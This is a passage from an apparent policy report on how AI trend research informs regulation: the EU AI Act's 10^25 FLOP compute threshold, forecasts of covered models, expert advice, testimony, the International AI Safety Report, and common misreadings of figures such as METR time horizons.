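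The purpose of the threshold is documented. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that 10^25 is there to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. It cites Epoch, but only for the estimate that such a model costs tens of millions of euros to train. Epoch published that estimate in 2024, and the EU's institutions had reached their agreement in December 2023, so it can't have influenced the choice. (Clark's figure of $10 million is lower largely because he assumed 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed that Meta used for Llama, his method gives about $21 million.)

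The number has no published derivation. Article 51 states it without explanation, and the recitals, which give the reasons for the Act's provisions, describe compute only as one useful approximation of a model's capabilities. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Heim and Sevilla wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The study describes the threshold as "likely established" to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. If Sevilla, Epoch's director, had known that his data produced the number, the study would have been a natural place to mention it. The Joint Research Centre began its internal study of the technical questions after the December 2023 agreement, although it had supported the legislative process since 2020 and may have given unpublished advice.

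Epoch probably had some influence. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted to know which models a threshold would cover needed outside estimates, and Epoch had the largest public collection. But a negotiator could have arrived at 10^25 by dividing the American figure by ten. Internal documents from the negotiations or a participant's account could settle the question.

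Epoch's role in later decisions is better documented. The Joint Research Centre engaged Sevilla as one of the study's authors, and the study cites Epoch's data throughout. The Commission says it drew on the Centre's experts for its 2025 guidelines.

### Why a fixed line ages

Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 in the doubling-time formula gives the time a quantity takes to grow tenfold. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about 17 months and a hundredfold in just under three years. The largest model in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the EU's threshold. If fivefold annual growth had continued from December 2023, the largest model would have been about 500 times the threshold by October 2026, and even models well behind the leaders would have been far above it.

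Algorithmic progress pulls the other way, because it brings the abilities that first concerned legislators within reach of models well below the line.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for a regulator that wants to supervise only the most advanced models, because the frontier has moved up, and at the same time too high for one that wants to supervise every model with a particular ability, because that ability now takes less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* leaves the choice between these goals to policymakers, and trend data cannot settle it. The wording of the Act favours the first goal. Article 51(3), in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". However, the same paragraph gives improved algorithms as a reason to amend, and these could justify lowering the threshold as well as raising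 it.

### Forecasting how many models a line will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would exceed several thresholds by the end of 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Sam Manning works. The ranges are 90% intervals:

| Threshold | What they counted | Median | Range |
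|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

Epoch's projection starts from the largest training run, while Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI and divide it among models. To estimate how fast that total grows, they combined a figure of 6.3-fold a year for 2017 to 2023, from Epoch's data on notable models, with a figure of 3.4-fold a year from a separate analysis of chip supply and data centre construction. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold.

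They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving users and other work. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from earlier years. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 90% of the total. If the average model in that group had used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, there would have been about eight of them.

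The number of models above a threshold depends heavily on how large a share of training compute the biggest run takes. If that run uses half of the total, at most two developers can train a model of that size, but if it uses 5%, up to 20 can. The historical share was mostly between 10% and 50%, but Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 5% and adjusted their forecasts because they expected more developers to compete at the frontier. A market dominated by two or three companies would produce fewer models above the threshold for the same total compute.

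The forecast counts models rather than legal obligations. Some Chinese developers will never offer their models in Europe, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the Act would cover image and video generators. They also warned that companies that modify other people's models might add to the number, but the one-third rule, which the Commission published three months later, makes that much less likely. Epoch's list of notable models is also incomplete, so the forecast's medians are closer to lower bounds, especially for models far below the frontier.

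Epoch's projection, published a month later, implies a little over 100 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2029, if the count grows steadily between its medians for 2027 and 2030. That is within Kumar and Manning's range. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both teams used Epoch's database.

The counts since then can't yet confirm or refute the forecast. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Epoch's list in mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that Epoch could not rule out. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens more within months, but this is a prediction, not a count. If the number of models grew steadily from 30 to Kumar and Manning's median, it would reach about 65 by the end of 2026, so the expectation Bertuzzi reported is roughly in line with their forecast. Uncertainty about which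 existing models are above the threshold is still large enough to hide a sizeable error in the forecast.

The most useful result for someone designing a law is that the relative threshold would catch about as many new models in 2028 as in 2025, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But developers would find planning harder, because whether a model is covered depends on the size of a competitor's largest training run, which may be secret. The law would also have to specify what happens to a model once the frontier has moved more than tenfold beyond it, because the model would still be as capable as it was at release.

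### What the Commission's experts advised

*Training Compute Thresholds* is one of six reports on general-purpose models produced by a pool of 15 external experts, which the Joint Research Centre ran with the EU's AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The other five examine alternatives to compute thresholds and related questions, such as when a modified model becomes a new one and whether the number of users should count towards systemic risk. The reports express their authors' opinions, not the Commission's.

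The four authors recommended using compute to find the top 10 to 20 models. Regulators have limited capacity to evaluate models in depth, and in the authors' view many of those above 10^25 FLOP were previous-generation systems that probably did not pose systemic risk. The EU's practice differs from their advice on several points:

| Question | *Training Compute Thresholds* | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
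| Where should the line be? | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Which compute counts? | Everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions | Everything intended to enhance capabilities before deployment |
| When should a provider notify? | Usually 3–4 weeks before training, then after training and again when the model is final | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will be met |
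| When should the line change? | After reviews twice a year, possibly with a link to the largest run | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |

The recommended threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have met the paper's target for long. In Epoch's median projection, about 30 models exceed it by the start of 2027. The advice makes sense only if regulators both raise the threshold now and keep reviewing it. Another option in the paper is a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, which matches the relative threshold in Kumar and Manning's forecast. It would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which is within the target.

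Which compute to count has become more important as developers have moved some of it out of the main training run. The study cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for R1 on the later training that taught the model to reason. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^24 for later training, the main run alone is below the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it. The later training counts under both the study's definition and the Act's.

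Synthetic data is a harder case because using one model to write training text for another doesn't update any parameters, although training on that text later does. Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the computation to include. The study proposes including compute by default, because any narrower rule would give developers a reason to move compute into whatever the rule left out. It also warns that no standard method of measurement exists. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

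The advice and the rules on notification are closer than they look. The Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission from when it knows that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the guidelines cover the planning stage, because developers of large models have to allocate computing resources in advance. The study estimates that developers are certain enough of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run begins. A provider that uses its full two weeks would then notify the Commission between a week before the run starts and a week after. It would have little to report about the model's abilities at that point, which is why the study recommends two further notifications.

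They also suggested ways to catch false reports. Providers would calculate their compute by both the hardware method and the parameter method, and a large mismatch would prompt questions. Regulators would look into models that performed unusually well for their declared compute, and employees would have a protected way to report violations. Finding an undeclared training run is much harder. It might require cloud providers to check who their large customers are, and the authors considered it unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand that.

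### Is compute the right thing to regulate?

Recent changes in how AI systems work have strengthened some of critics' objections to using training compute in law. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get better answers by doing more computation each time someone uses them. None of that counts towards the threshold, so two models with equal training compute can differ widely in what they can do. Defenders reply that this extra computation works only if the underlying model is good, which still takes a great deal of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes this argument about current methods but concedes that the link between the main training run and capabilities has weakened. It adds that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

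Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a different gap. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Regulators can respond by counting some of the large model's compute towards the small one, and the study offers guidance on how to attribute it. This is practical when one company owns both models, but much harder when a developer has collected outputs from a competitor's model, because the developer won't know how much compute the competitor used and may not want to admit where the data came from.

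Efficiency gains are a problem for compute thresholds even when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the argument that DeepSeek has shown frontier capabilities to be possible with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is well below the EU's threshold. Defenders of thresholds answer that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train still larger models, so the largest training runs remain the most likely place for new dangers to appear. That is a good answer if the aim is early warning, but it doesn't help a government worried about a known danger, such as assistance with biological weapons, spreading to models trained with little compute. To cover those models, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it applied to far more developers than they could supervise.

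The most general complaint is that compute is a weak indicator of risk. A model's potential for harm also depends on who can use it, which tools it has and how well the rest of society is protected. Compute doesn't fully predict even ability. According to the study, it predicts average performance across many tasks to some extent, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task, and dangerous abilities are often specific ones. The Commission concedes some of this in its guidelines, which call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, as DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, reports.

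Defenders accept most of this and argue that a threshold is only a first filter. Regulators use it to choose which models to examine, and later tests assess how dangerous those models are. Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and only well-funded developers can use large amounts of it. Wrongly flagging a harmless model also does less harm than missing a dangerous one. The provider of a harmless model has to notify the Commission and argue its case, whereas a dangerous model that isn't flagged may get no scrutiny before release. The EU's rules only partly fit this defence, because a provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties unless it successfully contests the classification.

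The alternatives also have weaknesses. Revenue is easy to audit, and California's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. But revenue reflects past sales, so a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no products yet could escape those duties. Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. A company whose duties depended on a score would also have a reason to keep it low. The number of users, which the Commission can consider when it designates a model, indicates the scale of possible harm but is known only after release.

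A law can use several of these measures because they work at different stages. Compute is available first, and regulators can use it to anticipate which models to expect. Capability tests can then correct the compute threshold where it covers models it shouldn't or misses models it should cover. The Act already allows for this, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. However, the Commission can designate a smaller model only if someone notices it, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission about systemic risk.

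### The review of the 10^25 line

By the summer of 2025 there was broad support for changing the threshold. In July, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on the update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. It preferred to keep the change separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

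Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, based on MLex's reading of an internal Commission note. Two months later, the Commission had still made no commitment, despite requests from experts and governments. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable for companies.

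The Commission has since gained more technical help. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a European Commission press release of 1 June, announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts whose work includes classifying models. The panel's expertise includes compute measurement, so it could provide the regular technical review that the Joint Research Centre paper recommended.

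The EU also amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable. The AI Office can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

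The 10^25 FLOP threshold still appears to apply in late 2026, although the last detailed public report on the review is Bertuzzi's from April. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold now, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would normally have three months to object before it took effect. A developer planning a 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run for early 2027 should therefore expect to notify the Commission under the current threshold.

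## How does the evidence reach legislators and international reports?

The Joint Research Centre's study of compute thresholds is unusual because the advice, its authors and the EU's rules are all public, so anyone can compare the advice with the rules. Most trend research reaches lawmakers in ways that are harder to trace. Researchers brief officials in private, or a think tank quotes their figures to a committee. Some figures reach governments through international reports, often co-written by the researchers who produced the figures.

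### Briefings and commissioned work

In 2025, Epoch AI's staff briefed members of Congress at an AI conference run by the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that organises policy seminars. They also briefed congressional staff on Capitol Hill and the British government's AI directorate. Epoch AI lists these meetings in its report on the year but doesn't say which figures it presented or what the audience asked. Such privacy is normal and probably helps officials to ask basic questions, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the audience remembered the caveats or whether the briefings changed anyone's mind.

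Paid work is slightly better documented. Epoch carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the UK's science and technology department as a client for 2024–25 and the EU AI Office for "technical consultations" in 2026. The AI Office enforces the rules attached to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so it can use estimates of which models exceed it. The list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions when advising governments on sensitive topics, where its advice may matter most.

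Epoch discloses on the same page that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have paid it for work, and that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Legislators should still know about these ties, as they should for any other adviser.

Research can also reach officials through another organisation. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, told Epoch that he and his colleagues had relied heavily on its database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with that of other countries. He added that their report "informed conversations with senior policymakers in Germany". His account shows how the data reached policymakers, but Epoch collected it in a survey of its own users, and such conversations may not lead to decisions.

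### Testimony

Witnesses at a congressional hearing submit written statements, often with footnotes, so outsiders can check how they used the research. A House science subcommittee held one such hearing, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 8 April 2025. DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost, and some commentators took this as proof that US controls on chip exports had failed. Committee members didn't all start from the same facts. In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told teenagers in the audience that DeepSeek was AI "developed by the Chinese Communist Party", although DeepSeek is a private company.

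One question for the witnesses was whether DeepSeek's low cost departed from earlier trends. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, answered largely with trend data. He works at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank where Epoch gave a talk that year. In a footnote, Fist estimated that developing a model with a fixed level of performance costs about a quarter of what it did a year earlier, and concluded that DeepSeek-V3 "wasn't too far off the overall cost-efficiency trend". He cited two Epoch studies, one on chips and the other *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

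Fist's footnote gives no range for the fourfold figure. The algorithms study has a central estimate of about 2.8-fold a year, so cheaper computation must account for the remaining 1.4-fold. If the hardware figure is exactly right, the study's 95% interval implies that costs fall between 2.5-fold and 7.4-fold a year. Over 18 months, the central estimate implies an eightfold fall, with a range of about fourfold to twentyfold. A wide range of cost falls would therefore be consistent with the trend. Even the slowest rate in the interval supports Fist's main point that large falls in cost are normal in AI.

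Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also testified at the hearing on DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that the company's paper reported a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2,788,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. That figure covered only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. CSIS saw some merit in the claim that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the witnesses also warned against dismissing China's progress as mere imitation.

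Trend research can also lend authority to claims that go further than the evidence. In April 2026, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch told the House committee on competition with China that growth in chip power had driven "virtually every meaningful improvement in AI over the last decade". Ho and colleagues found that extra compute contributed more than better algorithms to improvements in language models, but that algorithms also contributed a great deal. Alperovitch's stronger claim suited his argument that access to chips decides who leads in AI.

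### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the big scientific assessments of climate change. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending governments agreed to support a shared review of the evidence. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK Government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), and the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

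Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the people involved in the latest edition divided the work:

| Group | Role |
|---|---|
| Chair (Yoshua Bengio) | Leads the writers and has ultimate responsibility for the report |
| Lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group | Draft the text and decide how to respond to comments |
| Outside specialists | Review early drafts |
| Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations | Gives technical feedback on the combined draft |
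| Senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | Review the combined draft |

The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. Governments can comment through their nominees but don't approve the text, whereas member governments of the UN's climate panel approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. An independent text can be blunter and quicker to produce, but governments may find it easier to ignore one they never agreed to. The 2025 panel included an official from the US Commerce Department, while the 2026 edition doesn't list the United States among the countries that nominated representatives.

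Trends researchers contributed to both editions. In 2025, the writing group of 28 included two Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Ho was also in the 2026 group, along with Tom Davidson, who sits on Epoch's board but is listed under his own research organisation, Forethought. Sam Manning, who helped forecast the number of models above the EU's threshold, worked on both editions. Nestor Maslej, editor-in-chief of Stanford's AI Index, was one of four core writers in 2026, and Sevilla was an informal reviewer. The contributor lists don't show who wrote which passage. The writers also included people who doubt that AI will transform society quickly, such as Sayash Kapoor.

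Trend data is central to the discussion of capabilities in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Its charts of benchmark scores, training compute and AI company revenue use Epoch's data, and its chart of time horizons uses METR's research. The report uses these trends to make conditional projections. For example, if time horizons at an 80% success rate keep doubling every seven months, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. The report also presents four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible, so an extended trend line is not the report's forecast.

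A yearly report has trouble keeping up with its sources. The February 2026 edition put the 50% time horizon of the most capable systems at just over two hours, but METR had published an estimate of more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in January. Writing on the previous edition finished on 5 December 2024, but OpenAI announced much better test results for its o3 model before publication, so Bengio added a note at the front. Bengio (2025) acknowledged in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of a series of shorter updates, that one annual report could not keep pace.

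Review by more than a hundred experts doesn't remove every inconsistency either. According to the 2026 edition's summary of its section on future capabilities, the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. On the next page, the figure is roughly 3,000-fold if current growth continues. A minister's adviser who reads only the summary will see a number about 25 times smaller. At fivefold a year, three years of growth gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the two passages may have used different start or end dates.

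### One figure across three editions

The report's estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a March 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who warned that their data was noisy.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out two months later. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), changed the number, and the 2026 edition changed it again.

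| Document | Improvement per year | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 2.8-fold (1.8–5.3) | Average for pre-training (the main training run) over 2012–2023 |
| Interim report, May 2024 | 1.5–3-fold | Recent gain in "algorithmic efficiency" |
| First edition, January 2025 | 3-fold | Pre-training efficiency, with "higher uncertainty" |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 2–6-fold | A projection in the summary, a past trend from "a 2024 study" in the main text |

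The 2026 edition cites Ho and colleagues directly and keeps the most important point about their result, that the rate is very uncertain. In other ways it is less informative than the previous edition. It omits the central estimate, so a reader can't tell that threefold is more likely than sixfold. It also doesn't mention that the data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, and the summary presents a measurement of the past as a projection.

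Even the rounding matters once the rate compounds. Over five years, the ends of the original interval, halving times of 14 and 5 months, give improvements of about 20-fold and 4,100-fold. The rounded rates of twofold and sixfold a year give 32-fold and about 7,800-fold. Ho was the study's first author and was in the writing group for both full editions, so including the original researcher doesn't guarantee that a report will keep the details. A report this broad has space for only a sentence or two on each number, and anyone who wants to base a rule on a figure should go back to the original study.

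### The AI Index and official citations

Stanford's AI Index is a more conventional reference work with a short version for policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) opens with the gap between companies and the public sector. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. A later chart shows 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. All of these charts use Epoch's data, so they depend on Epoch's judgement of which models are notable. A European politician who quotes the count of three may not know that Epoch chose which models to include.

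The Index and the Safety Report can also appear to conflict. According to Stanford HAI, the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, or grows 5.3-fold a year. The Safety Report published a few months earlier put growth for the most advanced models at fourfold a year. Over five years, the first rate compounds to about 4,100-fold and the second to about 1,000-fold. The difference comes partly from which models each figure covers and partly from rounding, and neither is obvious from the headline numbers.

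The Index is also linked to Congress through Jack Clark, who sits on its steering committee and estimated what it would cost to reach the US and EU thresholds. In September 2022, he testified to a Senate committee about American leadership in computing. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) identified himself as a co-founder of Anthropic, co-chair of the AI Index and member of a national advisory committee on AI. A senator could have taken his evidence as coming from a neutral data project or from a company with a stake in the outcome.

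Many governments and official bodies cite the research. Henshall reported that the Dutch government's vision on generative AI, a parliamentary document from January 2024, drew on Epoch's work. Epoch's own selection of mentions from 2025 includes a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency's study of AI and electricity. Forecasting AI's electricity use requires estimating how many chips companies will run and how much power they will draw, so officials need trend data for this whatever their views on AI.

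A citation shows that an official found the source and considered it respectable enough to name, but not whether the number shaped a decision or was added afterwards to support one. Even close involvement doesn't guarantee that a regulator will follow the advice. The Joint Research Centre's experts had an official commission and a direct route to the regulator, but the EU has still not raised its threshold to the 10^26 FLOP they recommended. Ideas can also spread without any citation. When John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, opened a hearing in June 2025, he described an AI race driven by "algorithms, compute, and data", according to the transcript from U.S. Congress. OpenAI's 2018 analysis started from the same three inputs, but by 2025 the idea was so common that nobody could trace his words to a particular researcher.

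Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a briefing, or an official's account of what the office would have done without the figure. Such evidence is rare because drafts are usually confidential and officials have little reason to credit outsiders.

### Writing three sentences for a legislator

Suppose a legislator wants to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train, and asks how long it will be before cheaper models can do the same things. By Clark's estimate, $100 million is roughly the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The best-known evidence is the result from Ho and colleagues, a halving time of eight months with an interval of 5 to 14. An analyst could write:

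> Two years from now, better training methods alone could let a developer match today's $100 million AI model for about $12 million. The cost could range from $4 million to $30 million, and some newer studies suggest it could be even lower. We would raise our estimate if developers made no major change in how they design and train models over the next year, and lower it if small companies caught up with today's leaders sooner than the estimate implies.

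The first sentence uses dollars because few legislators have a feel for FLOP, and because the cost determines who can afford to build the model. Two years contain three eight-month halvings, which reduce $100 million to $12.5 million. The sentence includes "alone" because this calculation assumes that the price of computation stays the same. If total costs fell fourfold a year, as in Fist's testimony, the result would be about $6 million.

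The second sentence applies the ends of the interval to the same two years. With a halving time of 14 months, the cost falls to about $30 million, and with five months it falls to just under $4 million. The analyst leaves out "95%" because the interval describes the average rate up to 2023, and applying it to the next two years adds uncertainty that nobody has measured. The analyst should mention the newer studies because they cover more recent models and mostly found faster progress. Even at $30 million, the cost would have fallen by more than two thirds, so a fixed $100 million threshold would need an early review at any rate in the interval. The exact figure would matter more to someone deciding how many staff a regulator needs.

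The third sentence gives the legislator's staff something to watch for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that progress comes in jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, on which current language models are based. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. If gains depend on rare changes like these, two years could easily pass without one.

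In the same experiments, very small models gained much less, about eightfold in total, whereas halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would compound to more than 90,000-fold. A company with little compute may therefore benefit less from new methods than the average rate implies. This is too much detail for the briefing, but the analyst should have it ready in case the legislator asks whether a start-up could build the $12 million model.

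## Which trend figures get misread, and why?

An analyst who writes three careful sentences for a legislator can't control how others use them. A newspaper may print the $12 million without the range, or a lobbyist may compare it with a figure that includes salaries. The best-known misreadings of AI trend figures also began with a number that was a reasonably good answer to the question its makers had asked.

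| Figure | Misreading | Type of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 | It will keep doing so | Extrapolation past the data | Overstates progress |
| A model has a 12-hour time horizon | It can work alone for 12 hours | Wrong unit | Usually overstates ability |
| Time horizons double every few months | AI gets twice as good every few months | Proxy taken for the target | Overstates progress |
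| The estimate is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 | The estimate is 12 hours | Dropped interval | Overstates certainty |
| DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million | Developing the model cost $5.6 million | Part taken for the whole | Understates the cost of advanced AI |
| A chatbot reply costs ten times as much as a search | It uses ten times as much electricity | Wrong unit | Overstates energy use |
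| 5% of organisations got clear results from specialised AI tools | 95% of AI pilots fail | Part taken for the whole | Understates AI's usefulness |

### Compute growth after 2018

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). According to AI Impacts, OpenAI's researchers picked well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. They called the trend a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, "as long as this trend continues". According to Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of what a skilled person can.

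The trend didn't continue. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in the series, appeared in October 2017. At the same rate of growth, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that month, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Stanford's AI Index for 2019 still gave 3.4 months as the doubling time since 2012, although the data had ended two years earlier.

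Some readers saw the problem early. In a July 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey warned that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel argued that the data could also support the opposite of Brockman's conclusion. If recent progress had needed a 300,000-fold increase in compute, progress might slow once nobody could pay for another such increase.

In 2022, the volunteers who went on to found Epoch estimated that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 200,000, and a 5.7-month one by about 1,500. OpenAI did edit its original post, but on a smaller point, changing the Moore's law doubling time it used for comparison from 18 months to two years.

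Anyone who had concluded in 2020 from the pause that growth was over would have made the opposite mistake. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, used roughly 160 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Hours of whose time?

METR's time-horizon chart has an unusually wide audience for a technical measurement. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a version of the same feature, adds that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, though some people also treat it as evidence about the latter.

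A time horizon is stated in hours, so readers can easily mistake it for how long an AI can work without help. The hours measure how long tasks take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, timed experts on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. Running all night without achieving anything wouldn't raise an agent's time horizon.

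The type of work also matters. In November 2026, Faisal used the headline "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". A week of ordinary work is mostly small jobs that depend on knowing the project and the people involved, whereas METR's long tasks are single, self-contained projects. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

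The headline also leaves out the success rate. A model that succeeds 50% of the time is useful to a programmer who checks every result, but much less useful to a company that sends the output straight to customers. The 50% is also an average, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks the model does reliably can get more from it than the average suggests.

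Another common error is to treat AI's time horizon on software tasks (the length of task it can complete) as a measure of AI in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) attributed to METR the finding that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A month earlier, one of the measure's creators had published a list of misreadings, which explains that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated (METR, 2026). Even if people have to step in half as often, the AI's failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

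OpenAI's records of its own research show how large the gap can be. In October 2026, its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimates human times and success rates differently from METR. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. The agents improved rapidly, having completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour assignments in March.

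Test scores can be misread in the same way. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the moment AGI arrived. The model's headline score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard software setup, rather than one tailored to OpenAI's models. The benchmark's organisers said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

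### Reading too little into the chart

People can also dismiss time horizons too quickly. A sceptic might ask why people still write their own emails if AI can do one-hour tasks. Epoch AI took up this question when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Some people may underuse AI, but Epoch thought the systems' abilities and limits were more important reasons. The fact that people still write their own emails is good evidence against applying the chart to work in general, but it is little evidence about whether AI is improving at software.

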